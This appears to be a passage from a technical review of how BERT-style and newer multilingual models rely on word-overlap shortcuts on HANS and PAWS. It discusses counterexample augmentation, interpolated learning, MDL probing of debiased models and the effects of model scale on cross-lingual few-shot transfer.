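Min and colleagues added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the full training set and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each size. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule is wrong rose from 28% to 73%. Accuracy on the pairs where the rule is right fell, but the two accuracies were similar in the best model, so BERT had not merely stopped answering "entailment".

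Accuracy on plain swaps of subject and object reached only 53% with 101 pairs, but 100% with 405, about one training pair in a thousand. Increasing the number from 405 to 1,215 brought moderate and inconsistent gains on the other constructions.

Accuracy also improved on sentences unlike the added ones, rising from 33% to 83% on pairs with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on pairs with phrases such as "behind the manager". Min and colleagues infer that BERT already represented much of this grammar after pretraining, but that MNLI had too few examples that required it. Accuracy on passive sentences remained low, at 13%, which suggests that BERT lacked the necessary representation for them. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words did not help.

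Reversing who does what in a German training example would take more than a change of word order, because German articles mark these roles. "Der Anwalt sah den Schauspieler" means that the lawyer saw the actor. Swapping only the articles gives "Den Anwalt sah der Schauspieler", which means that the actor saw the lawyer. Pairs like these could teach a model to use case, if the encoder represents case well enough.

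When Yanaka and Mineshima added 700 pairs from their Japanese challenge set to the training data, mBERT mostly just predicted "entailment" less often.

It is also unknown how many counterexamples a small bucket would need. A bucket holds far fewer than 400 pairs, but two counterexamples among 24 pairs would be a much larger share than 405 among nearly 393,000. An easier option is to add the counterexamples in English, though their effect may not survive adaptation to another language. Min and colleagues worked only in English, so they did not test this. Chinese HANS would be a suitable test, since some resistance to the overlap rule carries over from English to Chinese.

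### Interpolating between examples

Writing counterexamples requires knowing which cue to contradict. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, avoid this by letting a weak model find the exceptions. Their method has three steps:

1. They train a very small model on the task. It learns mostly the easy patterns, so the examples it gets wrong are likely to be those where a shortcut fails. They call these minority examples and the rest majority examples.
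2. For each majority example *x*, they randomly pick a minority example *x′* with the same label and blend the two summary vectors: z = (1 − λ) · f(x) + λ · f(x′). They draw λ at random between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always counts for at least half.
3. The main model trains on *z* with the shared label. Minority examples keep their own vectors.

Blending a majority example that is an entailed pair with high word overlap and a minority example that is an entailed pair with little overlap produces a vector that still represents an entailed pair but has a weaker trace of overlap. If this happens throughout training, overlap becomes a less reliable predictor of the label. Drawing λ from the full range from 0 to 1 gave much worse results.

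BERT-base trained this way scored 75.6% on HANS, compared with 62.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its MNLI accuracy barely changed (84.6% against 84.9%). When the model was trained on ordinary question pairs, the method raised its PAWS score from 33.8% to 56.9%. Nine other methods for reducing shortcuts did worse on both HANS and PAWS. Training took five hours instead of four.

The HANS gain is less impressive because ordinary fine-tuning can score about as high. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with two training programs and got 54% on HANS with one and 69% with the other. With RoBERTa-large, ordinary fine-tuning gave them 80% and 82%, while Korakakis and colleagues report 74.7% for ordinary training and 80.1% for their method. So the method may partly make up for a weak baseline.

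The gain on PAWS is harder to get by other means, but the result is still poor. Even T5-3B, with three billion parameters, reached only 65.1% with the new method, which is lower than the roughly 70% it would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

Another of their experiments also looks wrong. After they randomly changed 5% of the training labels, the ordinary BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.9% to 41.8%, compared with 64.8% for their method. Changing so few labels should not lower accuracy that much, so the cause may be a fault in the training rather than the noise.

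Korakakis and colleagues tested only English and list other languages as unexplored. Neither they nor Min and colleagues studied few-shot adaptation to another language. The transfer studies by Zhao and colleagues, Schmidt and colleagues, and Jundi and Lapesa did not use a challenge set to test for cues that models might learn from the few-shot examples. None of these papers therefore tests a remedy on a target-language challenge set after few-shot adaptation.

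### Debiased models can encode the cue more clearly

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested whether a model with a better HANS score still uses word overlap. They looked inside models trained for inference and for fact verification, the task of judging whether evidence supports a claim.

They studied several training methods that use a second, deliberately biased model. Debiased focal loss, for example, gives each training example the weight

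(1 − p_b)^γ,

where *p_b* is the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example that the biased model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, and one to which it gives only 30% has a weight of 0.49. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the cue doesn't explain. Another method, product of experts, multiplies the probabilities of the two models during training and uses only the main model afterwards. Confidence regularisation makes the main model less sure of examples that the biased model finds easy.

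They used a probe to measure how much a trained model encodes about word overlap. They froze the model, took its summary vectors for many sentence pairs, and trained a linear classifier to predict from each vector whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Half the pairs had this property, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Accuracy alone is a crude measure, because a probe may succeed only after a great deal of training. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore used the same measure as Lovering and colleagues, minimum description length, which also takes account of how quickly the probe learns. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) introduced this kind of probe and reports that its results are more stable than those of standard ones. They express the result as compression:

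compression = bits needed without the vectors / bits needed with them

With two equally common labels, encoding 1,000 labels takes 1,000 bits without the vectors, about 310 bits at a compression of 3.2, and about 210 bits at 4.8. Higher compression means that the overlap property is easier to extract.

| BERT model | Compression for overlap | Accuracy on HANS pairs where the overlap rule is wrong |
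|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | not applicable |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | 4.0 | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss with a tiny biased model | 4.8 | 75.3% |

Every debiased model in the table did better on HANS than the ordinary model, and the overlap property was easier to extract from each of them. Higher compression doesn't always come with a larger gain, since confidence regularisation has the second-highest compression and the smallest gain on HANS.

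A probe measures whether information is present, not whether the classifier relies on it. A model may need to represent which pairs have high overlap in order to handle them more cautiously. Inference models also have to take overlap into account, as Joshi and colleagues argue, so removing every trace of it would be undesirable.

However, the result is concerning for few-shot transfer because fine-tuned models tend to use features that are easy to extract. If a developer debiases a model in English and then trains it on 24 German pairs in which high overlap happens to go with entailment, the second stage might quickly restore its reliance on overlap. None of these studies tested this, although it would not be hard to do.

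Korakakis and colleagues ran the same probe on their own models and report that interpolation makes overlap harder to extract. Compression was 2.7 with interpolation, 2.9 with ordinary training and up to 4.5 with the other methods. The standard deviation was 0.3, so the difference between 2.7 and 2.9 could be due to chance. Interpolation probably leaves overlap about as easy to extract as ordinary training does, while some of the other methods make it easier.

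Directly removing information about word cues has worked badly. Bhargava and colleagues projected BERT's vectors away from those of a model that represents only superficial features. HANS accuracy was 50.6%, about chance, and MNLI accuracy fell to 56%. They also encoded the premise and hypothesis separately, so that the network could not directly match words between them, but HANS accuracy was again close to chance.

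### Larger models and longer training

Some of the improvement comes from using large models and training them longer, without any special method. Bandel and colleagues found this with RoBERTa, and BERT-large shows the same pattern. After one pass over MNLI, BERT-large classified 27.6% of the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS correctly, and after six passes it classified 68.0% correctly. Accuracy on the entailed pairs fell from 91.1% to 82.6%, so the average rose by 16 points, while ordinary MNLI accuracy rose by less than one point.

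They suggest that larger models learn better from rare examples. To check this, they measured how well the models predict missing words before fine-tuning. By their measure, RoBERTa-large was 8% better than RoBERTa-base on common kinds of sentence and 33% better on improbable sentences. This result is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

Larger models don't always do better on HANS. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments, the four smallest versions of BERT, with 4 to 42 million parameters, all scored between 50% and 52%. ALBERT-base, which has only 11 million parameters but reuses them in every layer, scored 67% to 69%.

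Longer training does not eliminate the reliance on word cues either. Bandel and colleagues wrote 365 reading-comprehension questions that share many words with the text and tested whether models could tell if the text answers them. On the unanswerable questions, the encoder ELECTRA scored 53.7% in its base version and 71.4% in its large one, and five more passes over the training data added only about a point. ELECTRA-large was the best of their models on PAWS, but its overall accuracy of 56.6% was lower than a model would get by always answering "not a paraphrase".

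These results support using a large encoder for few-shot transfer and training it on English for longer than ordinary accuracy seems to require. They don't support making more passes over the few-shot examples, which will often include no counterexamples.

### Newer encoders and generative models

Newer multilingual encoders score higher on the standard tests. Marone and colleagues report that, on the languages that the 2025 encoder EuroBERT covers, the base version of mmBERT averaged 77.7% on XNLI and the smallest version of EuroBERT averaged 71.9%. On PAWS-X, mmBERT averaged 89.0%, but its scores ranged from 95.8% in English to 81.8% in Japanese.

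The smaller version of mmBERT nearly matched the base version on English XNLI (85.8% against 85.9%) but trailed it by three points in Hindi and more than four in Chinese, so the extra capacity mostly helped languages other than English. That is encouraging for transfer, but it doesn't show how either version would do on Chinese HANS. McCoy and colleagues found with 100 BERT models that ordinary accuracy is no guide to reliance on word overlap, and a gain of a few points on XNLI is no better a guide.

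Korakakis and colleagues fine-tuned two generative models, T5-3B and GPT-2-large, on English. With ordinary training, they scored 78.9% and 70.8% on HANS, and interpolation raised these scores to 84.5% and 77.4%. On PAWS, ordinary training gave 51.2% and 47.5%. Both models date from around 2019, so their scores don't measure what the generative models of 2026 can do. Current models can follow much harder arguments than the HANS sentences about who visited whom, so most of HANS should be easy for them. HANS has also been public since 2019, and a high score could partly reflect its presence in their training data. A newly written test set in the target language would avoid that problem and could also be used to test the small encoders.
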